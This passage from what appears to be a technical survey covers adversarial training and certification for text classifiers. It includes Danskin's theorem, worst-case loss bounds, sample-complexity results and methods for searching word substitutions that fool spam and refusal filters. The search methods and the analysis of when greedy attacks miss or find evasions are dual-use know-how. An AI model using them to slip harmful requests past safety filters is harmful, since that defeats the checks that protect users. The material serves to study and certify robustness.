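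### Danskin's theorem and a mistaken corollary

After a search finds the worst version of a text, adversarial training computes the gradient of the loss at that version and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If the step is small enough, this lowers the loss on that version. It is less clear whether it also lowers the largest loss over the whole set of versions, because a different version may become the worst one after the step.

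Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives the exact rate of change. Fix one text with its label, and let $\phi(\theta)$ be the largest loss over its perturbation set. Let $Z^*(\theta)$ contain every version that attains this maximum. The theorem requires the perturbation set to be compact, which is automatic for a finite set of texts, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ to exist and vary continuously. The rate at which $\phi$ changes as the parameters move in a direction $h$ is then

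$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{z \in Z^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, z, y).$$

If only one version attains the maximum, $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that version. A small step against this gradient lowers the worst loss, unless the gradient is zero.

Mądry and colleagues derived a stronger corollary, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst loss, even if there are several maximisers. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. The mistaken proof finds a positive rate of change along the gradient, which shows that the worst loss rises in that direction but not that it falls in the opposite one. The function $|x|$, for example, rises in both directions from zero. Cevher uses this function as a counterexample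 in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, since $|x|$ is the maximum of $x\delta$ over $\delta$ between −1 and 1.

A tie between two versions of a message shows how a step can backfire when improvement is possible. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in two parameters, both zero at the start. Measured from their common starting value, let the losses of the two versions be

$$\ell_1 = a + 2b, \qquad \ell_2 = a - 2b.$$

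Suppose the search happens to return the version with loss $\ell_1$, whose gradient is (1, 2), and training subtracts this gradient from the parameters.

| Change in $(a, b)$ | Change in $\ell_1$ | Change in $\ell_2$ | Change in the worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2), against the gradient of $\ell_1$ | −5 | +3 | +3 |
| (−1, 2), against the gradient of $\ell_2$ | +3 | −5 | +3 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

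The step lowers $\ell_1$ by 5 but raises $\ell_2$, and with it the worst loss, by 3. A smaller step still raises the worst loss, by 0.03 if the step is one hundredth as long. The direction (−1, 0) lowers both losses, but neither gradient alone gives this direction.

Adversarial training can still make progress even when its first step makes things worse. After the step to (−1, −2), $\ell_2$ is the larger loss and its gradient is (1, −2). Subtracting that gradient brings the parameters to (−2, 0), where both losses are 2 below their starting value. The error in the corollary removes a guarantee about each step but leaves open what happens over a long run of training, which neither version of the theorem settles for neural networks.

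### What remains true with one maximiser or finitely many

With a single maximiser, the ordinary method is correct only for small enough steps. If $\ell_2$ had started 0.5 below $\ell_1$ in the example, subtracting $t$ times the gradient of $\ell_1$ would lower $\ell_1$ by $5t$ and raise $\ell_2$ by $3t$. At $t = 1/6$, $\ell_2$ would reach the level where $\ell_1$ began, and any longer step would raise the worst loss. A step can therefore raise the worst loss when there is a near tie as well as an exact one, and a film review with $10^{31}$ versions may have many near ties.

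If a finite number of maximisers are tied, a program that knows them all can compute a safe direction. Latorre and colleagues call their method Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation for a finite set. The program finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, using non-negative weights that sum to one. In the example, the shortest average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), which weights them equally, so the program moves the parameters in the opposite direction, (−1, 0).

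The shortest average $v$ has a dot product of at least $\lVert v \rVert^2$ with each of the tied gradients, so by Danskin's theorem, a small step in the direction $-v$ lowers the worst loss at a rate of at least $\lVert v \rVert^2$. If $v$ is zero, then to first order, no direction lowers all the tied losses at once.

In practice no search can list all the maximisers, and it may not find even one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal solution to the inner problem may give a useless update direction, and describes a case where the computed direction is zero and training stops. Mądry and colleagues addressed this by considering only a region in which the local maximum found by PGD is also the global maximum. This supports the much weaker claim that a step makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

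Experiments with the corrected direction gave mixed results. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling values inside a network). Ordinary PGD training did better for networks with batch normalisation and the usual kinked activations, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

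On text, the apparent gains were misleading. Raina and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of film reviews, and its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 61.1%. But accuracy rose almost as much, to 59.3%, when they multiplied all the ordinary classifier's scores by a large constant. This changes no decision on any text, so it cannot change robust accuracy. It pushed the reported probabilities close to 100%, which left the attack with almost no signal to guide its search. They traced the corrected method's overconfidence to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length. Most of the gain disappeared once they adjusted the probabilities back to sensible values.

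### Can cross-entropy miss an adversarial example?

Robey and colleagues raise a different objection, which would hold even if the inner maximisation were exact. Cross-entropy divided by 0.693 is never below the zero-one loss, so the defender can limit errors by minimising it. But maximising this upper bound does not guarantee the attacker an error, because the version with the largest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly.

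Suppose, for example, that a classifier sorts news stories into ten topics. For one version of a story, it gives the correct topic a probability of 0.11, another topic 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The predicted label is still correct, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 = 2.21. For a second version, it gives the correct topic 0.49 and one wrong topic 0.51. The predicted label is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first version and miss the adversarial example.

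Robey and colleagues show that this can happen even with a linear classifier that has three labels and two inputs. The change that maximises cross-entropy leaves the correct label ahead, with a score of 0.2 against 0 for each of the others. Another change of the same size puts a wrong label ahead, with 0.57 against 0.43 for the correct one.

Their remedy is to give the attacker and the defender different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. For each wrong label, the attacker searches for the version of the input that most raises that label's score above the correct one's. It then picks the version with the largest difference across all wrong labels. If the searches are exact, a positive difference means that this version is an adversarial example, and a negative one means that none exists. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but on the version the attacker picked.

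When used to test trained models, the method came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's results on nine leading CIFAR-10 classifiers and ran about five times as fast. In training, its main advantage was stability. Accuracy under a 40-step attack fell from 45.9% at its best to 39.5% by the end of ordinary PGD training, but only from 45.2% to 45.0% with the new method. The best results were about equal, and the new method takes more compute because it runs a separate search for each wrong label.

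Training with cross-entropy instead of the zero-one loss still gives some guarantee on the classifier's robustness if the inner maximum is exact and turns out to be small. An adversarial example always has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, so the maximum over a set that contains one cannot be lower. Both versions in the news example are above this threshold. The limit from Markov's inequality therefore still holds, and Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that the change of loss voids all guarantees. Their objection does undermine the use of high-loss inputs as a test of robustness, and training in which the robust loss stays large, as it did on CIFAR-10.

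The objection does not apply to a filter with only two labels, such as a refusal filter that only chooses between blocking and passing. Its cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which always falls as the margin $m$ rises, so the version with the largest loss also has the smallest margin. If any allowed version has a negative margin, the one with the largest cross-entropy does too, and an exact search finds an adversarial example.

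Even an approximate search usually gains nothing from switching its objective from cross-entropy to the margin $m$. For two labels, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is the gradient of the margin multiplied by $-1/(1+e^{m})$. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so raising the loss and lowering the margin require the same move. The version of PGD used by Mądry and colleagues depends only on the sign of each gradient entry, so it takes the same path with either objective. The exception is a classifier so confident that the computer rounds $1/(1+e^{m})$ to zero, which leaves a search based on cross-entropy with no direction to follow.

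### Why one fixed filter may not be enough

The solution to the min-max problem is a single classifier, which the attacker can study before choosing a version of the text. Sometimes a defender could do better by choosing among classifiers at random. Suppose a spammer has two versions of a message, A and B, and the defender has two filters, F, which catches only A, and G, which catches only B. Whichever filter the defender installs, the spammer can send the version it misses, so the worst-case error is 1.

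If the defender instead picks F or G by tossing a coin after the spammer has sent the message, each version gets through half the time. If the spammer also tosses a coin, each filter misses half the messages. Neither side can then improve its result by changing its own choice alone, so this is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that both sides choose at random.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options on each side has such an equilibrium. Because the expected error is linear in each side's probabilities, it doesn't matter which side commits to its probabilities first. Without random choice, the order can matter a great deal. Here the best fixed filter has a worst-case error of 1, compared with 1/2 for the best random mixture.

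Alternating training can also cycle. If the defender starts with F, the spammer switches to B, the defender responds with G, the spammer returns to A, and the defender goes back to F. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that training in which each side repeatedly makes its best response may fail to converge, even for a linear classifier. In the paper's model, though, there is exactly one equilibrium without random choice, and its classifier is provably robust. A good fixed filter may therefore exist even when training fails to converge. In the spam example, adding a third filter that catches both versions would make random choice unnecessary.

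Random choice also does little to stop a spammer who can try again. If the defender tosses the coin once and keeps the chosen filter, a spammer who sends A and then B is certain to get one of them through. If the defender tosses again for each message, a spammer who sends ten copies of A has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one through.

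## Does a guarantee on the training data hold for new messages?

Training can show that a filter labels every allowed version of its training texts correctly, but users send other texts. The robust training error is the share of the $m$ training texts that have at least one wrongly labelled version:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell_{\mathcal{U}}(f;(x_i,y_i)).$$

The robust error $R(f)$ is the average of the same quantity over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A filter generalises robustly if its robust error is close to its robust training error. A filter that memorises every version of its training texts and passes everything else has a robust training error of zero but catches no new spam.

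### Finite perturbation sets

Learning theory bounds the gap by measuring how flexible the class of available classifiers is. A class shatters a set of texts if, for every way of giving each text one of two labels, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For the toy spam filter with eight adjustable word weights and an adjustable threshold, $d$ is 9. The number of training texts needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

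With an attacker, the relevant class consists of the classifiers' robust errors instead of the labels they assign. Each classifier has a robust error of 0 or 1 on each labelled text, and the relevant count is the number of different patterns of zeros and ones the class can produce on a set of these texts.

The Sauer-Shelah lemma gives the answer for finite perturbation sets. It states that a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $N \geq d$ points in at most $(eN/d)^d$ ways, far fewer than $2^N$ when $N$ is large. Suppose the robust errors shatter $m$ texts, each with at most $k$ allowed versions. The texts have at most $mk$ versions between them, which the classifiers can label in at most $(emk/d)^d$ ways. Those labels determine the robust errors, so there are no more patterns of robust errors than that. Shattering requires all $2^m$ patterns, so

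$$2^m \leq \left(\frac{emk}{d}\right)^d, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m \leq d\,\log_2\frac{emk}{d}.$$

Since $m$ appears on the right only inside the logarithm, it is at most of order $d \log k$. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2023) state this bound as a lemma in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* and credit it to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. A cruder count in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) gives the slightly weaker bound $d \log(dk)$.

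For the median film review, $k = 10^{31}$ and $\ln k$ is only about 71, so the inequality limits the VC dimension of the robust errors to about $111d$. But the bound depends on the largest perturbation set, and for the review with $10^{271}$ versions the limit is about $912d$. $k$ grows exponentially with the length of a text, so $\ln k$ grows only in proportion to the length.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's inequality converts such counts into sample sizes. The table lists these sizes for the adjustable toy filter. With that many training messages, we can be 95% confident that the robust error is within 5 percentage points of the robust training error for every choice of weights at once.

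| Allowed versions per message | Messages that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 (no attacker) | 369,000 |
| 16 | 455,000 |
| $10^{31}$ | 2.48 million |

Multiplying the attacker's options by $10^{31}$ raises the requirement less than sevenfold. All three figures are very conservative, as bounds of this kind usually are.

The bound is normally useless for large neural networks, because their VC dimension exceeds the number of training texts. It also assumes that someone can find out whether the classifier mislabels any version of a text, and few training methods can check $10^{31}$ versions.

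Ahmadi and colleagues analyse an algorithm that trains a series of classifiers, each time giving more weight to the versions that the last one got wrong, and outputs their majority vote. With enough data, the vote's robust error is at most twice the lowest robust error of any classifier in the class, plus a small $\varepsilon$. The number of rounds grows only with $\ln k$, but the algorithm stores a weight for every version of every text.

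Giving all versions equal weight avoids this bookkeeping but can produce a much less robust classifier. In an example by Ahmadi and colleagues with 200 texts and 100 altered versions of each, ordinary training selects a classifier with 99 errors spread over 99 texts instead of one with 100 errors on a single text. The first classifier has a robust error of 49.5%, and the second has 0.5%.

### Infinite perturbation sets

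A bound that grows with $\log k$ gives no guarantee when $k$ is infinite, as it is for a ball of images or embeddings. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, built a class with VC dimension at most 1 whose robust errors shatter arbitrarily many inputs.

A spam example has $m$ messages with infinitely many versions each, and no version belongs to two messages. Each subset of the messages has its own filter, which misses one version of each message in the subset and flags everything else. No two filters miss the same version, so their labels barely vary. Their robust errors still form every possible pattern across the $m$ messages.

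Montasser and colleagues extend this idea to a class in which training can fail however many examples it gets. For any sample size, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the class has no robust error, yet the classifier that training picks has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This holds for every proper learner, meaning any method that must output a member of the class. The training examples rule out classifiers that fail on them but cannot show which of the others fail on new inputs.

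An improper learner, which may output a classifier outside the class, can still succeed. In the spam construction, a majority vote of any three different filters flags every version of a message, because at most one of the three misses any given version. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper method works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. The number of training examples it needs does not depend on $k$, but may grow exponentially with $d$.

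They also asked whether, when $k$ is finite, ordinary robust training could succeed with a number of examples that grows only with a power of $\log k$. The $d \log k$ bound implies that it can. The earlier analysis in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022) required a number of examples that grows slightly faster than $k$, which is far too many to collect when $k$ is $10^{31}$.

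Another way to handle infinite sets is to make the comparison easier. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, let the attacker move an input by a distance $r$ but compare the learner with the best classifier for a slightly larger distance, $(1+\gamma)r$. The number of examples that one of their methods needs grows only linearly with the VC dimension and with the dimension of the space. This changes little for edit distance, because distances are whole numbers. With $r = 1$, any $\gamma$ below 1 leaves the perturbation set unchanged.

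A larger perturbation set can make the robust error easier to estimate. For strings of $n$ bits, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that the VC dimension of the robust errors falls to 1 if the attacker may change every bit. The attacker can then turn any input into any other, so every classifier that uses both labels fails on every input. A few examples are enough to estimate the robust error, but it is high for every useful classifier.

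### When robustness takes more data

Robust learning may need many more examples than ordinary learning, even when the number needed is finite. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple distribution, with two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in a space with $D$ coordinates. One example can be enough to train an accurate ordinary classifier, but a robust one needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{D}/\log D$ examples, whatever the training algorithm or type of model.

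Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates equals +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier uses a single example of the first class as its weights. A new point from that class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare. But an attacker who can move every coordinate by 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise, which makes this sum large, so the score can drop by about 20,300.

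Averaging 25 examples, after reversing the signs of those in the second class, removes most of the noise from the weights. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,800, leaving a score of about 4,200. The attacker had been exploiting noise in the weights that almost never causes errors on random inputs.

The size of the gap depends on the distribution, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) points out. In *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024) derive upper bounds for robust classifiers that match those for ordinary classifiers up to a constant. Matching upper bounds don't rule out a gap, because ordinary learning can need far fewer examples than its bound, as it does in Schmidt and colleagues' example. Schmidt and colleagues also found a similar gap in experiments on standard image collections.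 These results all concern numerical inputs, so they don't establish how large the gap is for word substitutions.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training a network long after it fits the training data usually does not hurt its test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, showed that adversarial training often does hurt accuracy on attacked test images if it continues too long. After a certain point, error on attacked training images kept falling while error on attacked test images rose, which they called robust overfitting. Stopping training at the best point matched the gains that researchers had claimed for most newer training methods, so some of the apparent progress came from when training stopped.

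Researchers have since tried to prevent the drop in accuracy under attack late in training by adding penalties, perturbing the network's weights slightly and using special step-size schedules. Robey and colleagues attribute the drop to the surrogate loss, because it almost disappeared when they gave the attacker a separate objective.

Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The two objectives are equivalent when there are two labels, so a two-label filter should not suffer from robust overfitting if the objective is the only cause. Their experiments used ten image classes, so they do not test this prediction. A shortage of data is also a plausible cause, given Schmidt and colleagues' results.

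### What 1,000 certified texts can prove

A separate test set avoids most of these difficulties. The VC bound has to cover every classifier that training might have chosen, while a test on new texts only has to cover the finished filter. The test's statistical guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the filter's VC dimension or on how it was trained.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 texts independently from $\mathcal{D}$, and the filter labels all of them correctly with a certificate for each. If the true share of texts without a correct, certified label were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

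$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.0030.$$

With 95% confidence, the share is therefore at most 0.3%. The robust error is also at most 0.3%, because certified accuracy never exceeds robust accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit of 3.9%, because it does not take into account that no text failed. A single failure would raise the exact limit to about 0.47%. The tester would need about three million texts without a failure to show that fewer than one text in a million fails.

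The test texts must not be used in training or in deciding when to stop it. If a developer tries 20 filters on the same 1,000 texts and keeps one that passes them all, a simple correction for the 20 attempts raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. If a filter withstands 1,000 attacks but has no certificates, the 0.3% limit applies only to its failure rate under those attacks.

### Guarantees over nearby distributions

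The 0.3% limit applies to the distribution that supplied the test texts. Wasserstein robust optimisation extends a guarantee to every distribution within a certain distance of it. Let $c(z,x)$ be the cost of changing message $x$ into $z$. The Wasserstein distance $W_c(P,\mathcal{D})$ is the lowest average cost of turning $\mathcal{D}$ into another distribution $P$. If the correct labels stay fixed, the largest average loss within a budget $\rho$ is

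$$\sup_{W_c(P,\mathcal{D}) \leq \rho} \mathbb{E}_{P}[L(\theta,z,y)] = \min_{\gamma \geq 0}\left\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_z \big(L(\theta,z,y) - \gamma\,c(z,x)\big)\Big]\right\}.$$

The left-hand side requires a search over all nearby distributions. The right-hand side, its dual, requires only a separate search for each message. The attacker chooses the version of the message with the largest loss after subtracting a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of change, and the term $\gamma\rho$ accounts for the budget. Any $\gamma$ gives a valid upper bound, and the smallest of these bounds equals the left-hand side.

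For example, suppose half of all messages are "Win free cash now" and half are "Win cash now, win free cash". Each permitted swap on the toy filter counts as 1, and the loss is 1 if a message passes. The first message needs three swaps to pass and the second never passes. The inner maximum is thus $1-3\gamma$ for the first message, or 0 if that is negative, and always 0 for the second. With a budget of $\rho = 0.3$ swaps per message, the best penalty is $\gamma = 1/3$ and the worst average loss is 0.1. Because the budget limits only the average number of swaps, the attacker can reach this loss by making three swaps in each of a tenth of all messages and none in the rest.

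Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) used this dual for neural networks in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They assumed the loss is smooth in a numerical input and the cost curves upwards, as squared distance does. If $\gamma$ is large enough, subtracting $\gamma c$ outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The inner problem is then strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient steps approach quickly. These steps can compute the inner maximum almost exactly, and the formula gives a provable bound once an allowance for the finite sample is added.

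The dual formula still holds for discrete inputs, but strong concavity fails because there are no intermediate points between two words. With a penalty of 0.2 per swap, no single swap in "Win free cash now" gains anything to offset the penalty, so a search that accepts only improving swaps stays at its starting value of 0. The true maximum is 0.4, reached after three swaps. A proof for text therefore needs the exact inner maximum or an over-estimate of it, as in ordinary adversarial training.

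### When the attacker chooses the request

In the example with two messages, the average loss can't exceed 50% however many swaps are allowed, because one of the messages never gets through. But a spammer who sends only reworded copies of the other message succeeds every time. The same problem affects a refusal filter, because the attacker chooses the harmful request as well as its wording.

Testing on ordinary traffic can easily miss failures, since few ordinary requests are harmful and failures may be concentrated in one subject. Ahmadi and colleagues study guarantees for separate groups of inputs. Their bounds include the sampling error $\varepsilon$ divided by the group's share of the distribution, so for a subject that makes up one request in a thousand, $\varepsilon$ must be well below 0.001 before the bound is informative.

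Developers can instead test on a collection of harmful requests, but the 0.3% limit then applies to requests drawn the same way as that collection. If attackers send no request more than $B$ times as often as the tester drew it, their success rate is at most $0.3\% \times B$. This limit is 30% at $B = 100$ and exceeds 100% from about $B = 334$, where it no longer rules anything out. If attackers send a kind of request that the tester could never have drawn, no finite $B$ exists, and the 1,000 certificates don't limit how often such requests get through.

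## How is the worst input found when there is no gradient over words?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds adversarial images by small steps, but it cannot search over words, because replacing a word such as "free" means choosing another whole word. The inner maximisation becomes a combinatorial problem in which the attacker chooses which words to swap and a substitute for each. The median film review has $10^{31}$ versions, and a program that checked a billion per second would need about 300 trillion years to check them all.

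### How hard is the search?

A cleverer program can't always avoid this. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proves that the problem is NP-hard. The proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. If the list is 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target is 16, the answer is yes, because 3 + 5 + 8 = 16. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for long lists of large numbers.

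This becomes an attack on a filter if each word's embedding is one of the numbers and each word has a single substitute whose embedding is 0. Choosing which words to keep then means choosing a subset of the numbers. If the filter passes a message only when its embeddings add up to the target, anyone who can find a passing version can solve the subset-sum problem. The printed proof maximises the distance from the target when it should minimise it, but the general result still holds after the correction. The filter can be very simple, because a network with two hidden units can compute the distance between a sum and a target.

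NP-hardness describes the worst case over all classifiers. For some classifiers the search is easy.

### Classifiers with an exact answer

On the toy spam filter, the possible swaps in "Win free cash now" lower the score by 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because the filter only adds up weights, the worst $k$ swaps are those with the $k$ largest drops. To find the worst five swaps in a text of 100 words with eight alternatives each, a program computes 800 drops, keeps the largest for each word and adds up the top five. This gives the exact worst case over $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ versions.

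Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, used this property to train linear classifiers against an attacker who deletes up to $K$ features, such as words. They measured errors with the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin $m$, or 0 if that is negative. The worst deletions remove the $K$ features that contribute most to the margin. If those contributions sum to $s$, the robust loss is $\max(0, 1 - m + s)$.

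Training still has to minimise over the weights while the attacker maximises over the deletions. Globerson and Roweis removed the inner maximum by replacing it with its dual:

$$s = \min_z \Big\{ Kz + \sum_j \max(0,\, c_j - z) \Big\}.$$

The same formula works for the toy filter's swaps, with the four drops as the $c_j$. For two swaps, $z = 0.5$ gives the exact answer, 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. Setting $z = 0.2$ gives 1.6, and no choice of $z$ gives less than 1.5. Since the inner and outer problems are now both minimisations, a solver can choose the weights and the values of $z$ together. The result is a convex quadratic program, so the solver can find the best weights for the training set, which can't be guaranteed for a neural network. The hinge loss is at least 1 on any mistake, so an average robust loss of 0.1 means that at most 10% of the training texts are open to attack.

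With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 features, training an ordinary linear classifier of this type involves about 2,000 variables, while training the robust version involves about a million. Globerson and Roweis considered roughly that size feasible in 2006. Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, instead solve an approximation by linear programming and analyse how tight it is.

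Globerson and Roweis trained spam filters on only 50 messages. On a public collection, the robust filter made fewer errors than a standard linear classifier even when no words were missing. On one author's mail, it was better until about 20 of the 185 terms were missing, after which both filters did no better than always guessing the more common label. These experiments are weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined spammer. In the matching tests on handwritten digits, the deletions were random, and the best value of $K$ was well below the number of pixels deleted.

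The worst deletions can be harder to find when the attacker is weaker. Globerson and Roweis also considered an attacker who must delete the same $K$ features from every message. This attacker can do less damage, but a program can no longer find the worst deletions for each message separately. With 57 features and $K = 10$, there are about 43 billion possible sets of deletions, and Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to avoid comparing them all.

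### Finding the cheapest change

Instead of fixing a limit on the size of the change, an attacker can search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Kulynych and colleagues do this by running A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, on their graph of permitted changes. At each step, A\* explores the version with the smallest sum of its distance from the original and its estimated distance to a version that fools the classifier. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, the first successful version that A\* selects is also the closest to the original.

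No swap on the toy filter lowers the score by more than 0.9, so a message with a score of 1.7 needs at least two swaps. This is a valid estimate for A\*, which would use it to find that the true minimum is three. The message is therefore certified against any attacker limited to two swaps.

For other classifiers, Kulynych and colleagues compute the estimate in a continuous space that contains all the permitted inputs. An attacker who may use any point in that space can do at least as well as one restricted to real texts, so the distance to the nearest adversarial point never overestimates the cost of reaching an adversarial text, provided that the costs in the graph are distances in the same space. This distance is easy to compute for a linear classifier, but for a deep network, computing it or a useful lower bound is itself a certification problem. Without a good estimate, A\* has to work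 through the versions in order of cost, and there may be far too many to search.

### What an embedding gradient can estimate

Although a text has no gradient over words, a network does have a gradient over embeddings. It gives the rate at which the score changes as a word's vector moves. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the vectors of two words gives an estimate of the effect of swapping one for the other:

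$$\text{change in score} \approx \nabla_{v_i} f \cdot (v_i' - v_i).$$

Here $f$ is the score, and $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are the embeddings of the word at position $i$ and its substitute. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every possible swap. The estimates for different words add together, so the search becomes as easy as on the toy filter.

The gradient-based estimate can be wrong because the gradient describes the score only near the original word's vector, and a synonym's vector can be far away. Suppose each embedding is a single number $e$, and the filter subtracts $\max(0, e - 0.5)$ from its score. At $e = 0$ the gradient is zero, so the estimated change from swapping in a word with $e = 1$ is also zero, but the swap actually lowers the score by 0.5.

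The errors are large in practice. Lei and colleagues tested several searches that could change up to 20% of the words in restaurant and business reviews. A search that relied on gradient estimates fooled a convolutional network on 9.1% of the reviews. One that ran the network on each candidate swap fooled it on 45.0% but took about seven times as long. A third search used the gradient to choose which words to consider and the network to compare the resulting texts. It fooled the network on 55.9% of the reviews and was faster than testing every swap. Part of its advantage came from random noise in that particular network, which obscured the effect of changing one word at a time.

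### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

The search that tests each swap is greedy. It makes the single change that lowers the score most, then the best second change given the first, and so on until the budget runs out. It may miss a better combination, but for some classifiers there is a limit to how much better that combination can be.

Let $g(S)$ be the largest drop in the score that an attacker can achieve by changing only words at the positions in $S$. Adding positions never reduces $g$, because the attacker can leave the extra words alone. The function is submodular if it also has diminishing returns, meaning that a new position adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

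$$g(A \cup \{i\}) - g(A) \;\geq\; g(B \cup \{i\}) - g(B) \qquad \text{for } A \subseteq B,\; i \notin B.$$

Suppose the best set of $k$ positions achieves a drop of $D$, and the greedy search has reached a drop of $G$. Adding the whole best set would gain at least the remaining gap, $D - G$. With diminishing returns, at least one of its $k$ positions must gain $(D - G)/k$ on its own. The greedy step gains at least as much, so it closes at least $1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ steps the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k D$, which is less than $D/e$, or 37% of $D$. The greedy search therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the largest possible drop.

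Lei and colleagues present this as a guarantee for the attacker, but a defender can use it too. If greedy search lowers the score by 0.9, the largest possible drop within the budget is at most 0.9/0.632, or about 1.42. A message with a margin of 1.7 is therefore certified, even though the search examined only a tiny fraction of the versions.

The formula's upper bound is loose. With two swaps on "Win free cash now", greedy search finds the true maximum drop of 1.5, but the formula allows a drop of up to 2.37, so it cannot certify the message as safe. Sorting the drops proves that the message is safe.

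### Which networks have diminishing returns?

Lei and colleagues state theorems for two kinds of simplified network. In both, the attacker tries to raise the score of a wrong label.

One is a convolutional network, which applies a set of pattern detectors to short windows of words, keeps each detector's highest value and outputs a weighted sum of these values. The theorem requires that the windows do not overlap, that no weight is negative and that no permitted substitute produces a lower response from any detector than the word it replaces. Returns diminish because a second word that triggers a detector adds nothing unless it produces a higher response than the first.

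This reasoning is sound if each window holds a single word and each word has one substitute, but it can fail with longer windows. Suppose a detector's highest value is 1, and another window has a response of 0 that rises by 1 for each of two words swapped. Swapping either word alone leaves the detector's highest value at 1, but swapping both raises it to 2.

The reasoning can also fail if a word has several substitutes, even when every window holds one word. Suppose a text has three words, A, B and C, and the network has three detectors, each starting at 0 with a weight of 1. One substitute for A raises the first two detectors to 1 each, and another raises the third to 1.9. The only substitute for B raises the first detector to 1, and the only one for C raises the second to 1. Greedy search picks A's first substitute and gains 2. Neither B nor C can then add anything, so the formula puts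 the ceiling at 3.16. But A's second substitute together with B and C gains 3.9, so the formula would falsely certify the text if its margin were 3.5. Diminishing returns also fail here, because allowing changes to B raises the best possible gain by 0.9 if only A can also change, but by 1.0 if both A and C can.

The other network reads the words in order and stores what it has read in a single number. It has diminishing returns if its weights on that number are positive and its activation, the function applied at each step, never decreases and curves downwards. No common activation curves downwards over its whole range. Lei and colleagues' experiments used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which also reads words in order but has 512 hidden units, so the theorem does not cover it.

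Neither theorem covers an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Its attention layers let each word's effect depend on all the others, and its weights have both signs, so two swaps together can lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a filter gives a score of 1 to any message that contains "free" or "win", and flags it. If a message contains both words, replacing either one alone leaves the score at 1, but replacing both gets the message through. A greedy search that stops when no single swap helps would report a drop of 0, and applying the formula to that result would falsely prove that no attack exists.

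Such redundant evidence is common in real messages, so a greedy result on a transformer is only a lower bound on the worst loss. Experiments on LSTMs also show that simple greedy search misses successful attacks. Kuleshov and colleagues compared a greedy search that ranks words by importance with beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of one. On the same review classifier, accuracy was 10.9% under the greedy search and 5.9% under beam search.

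### Training on the versions a search finds

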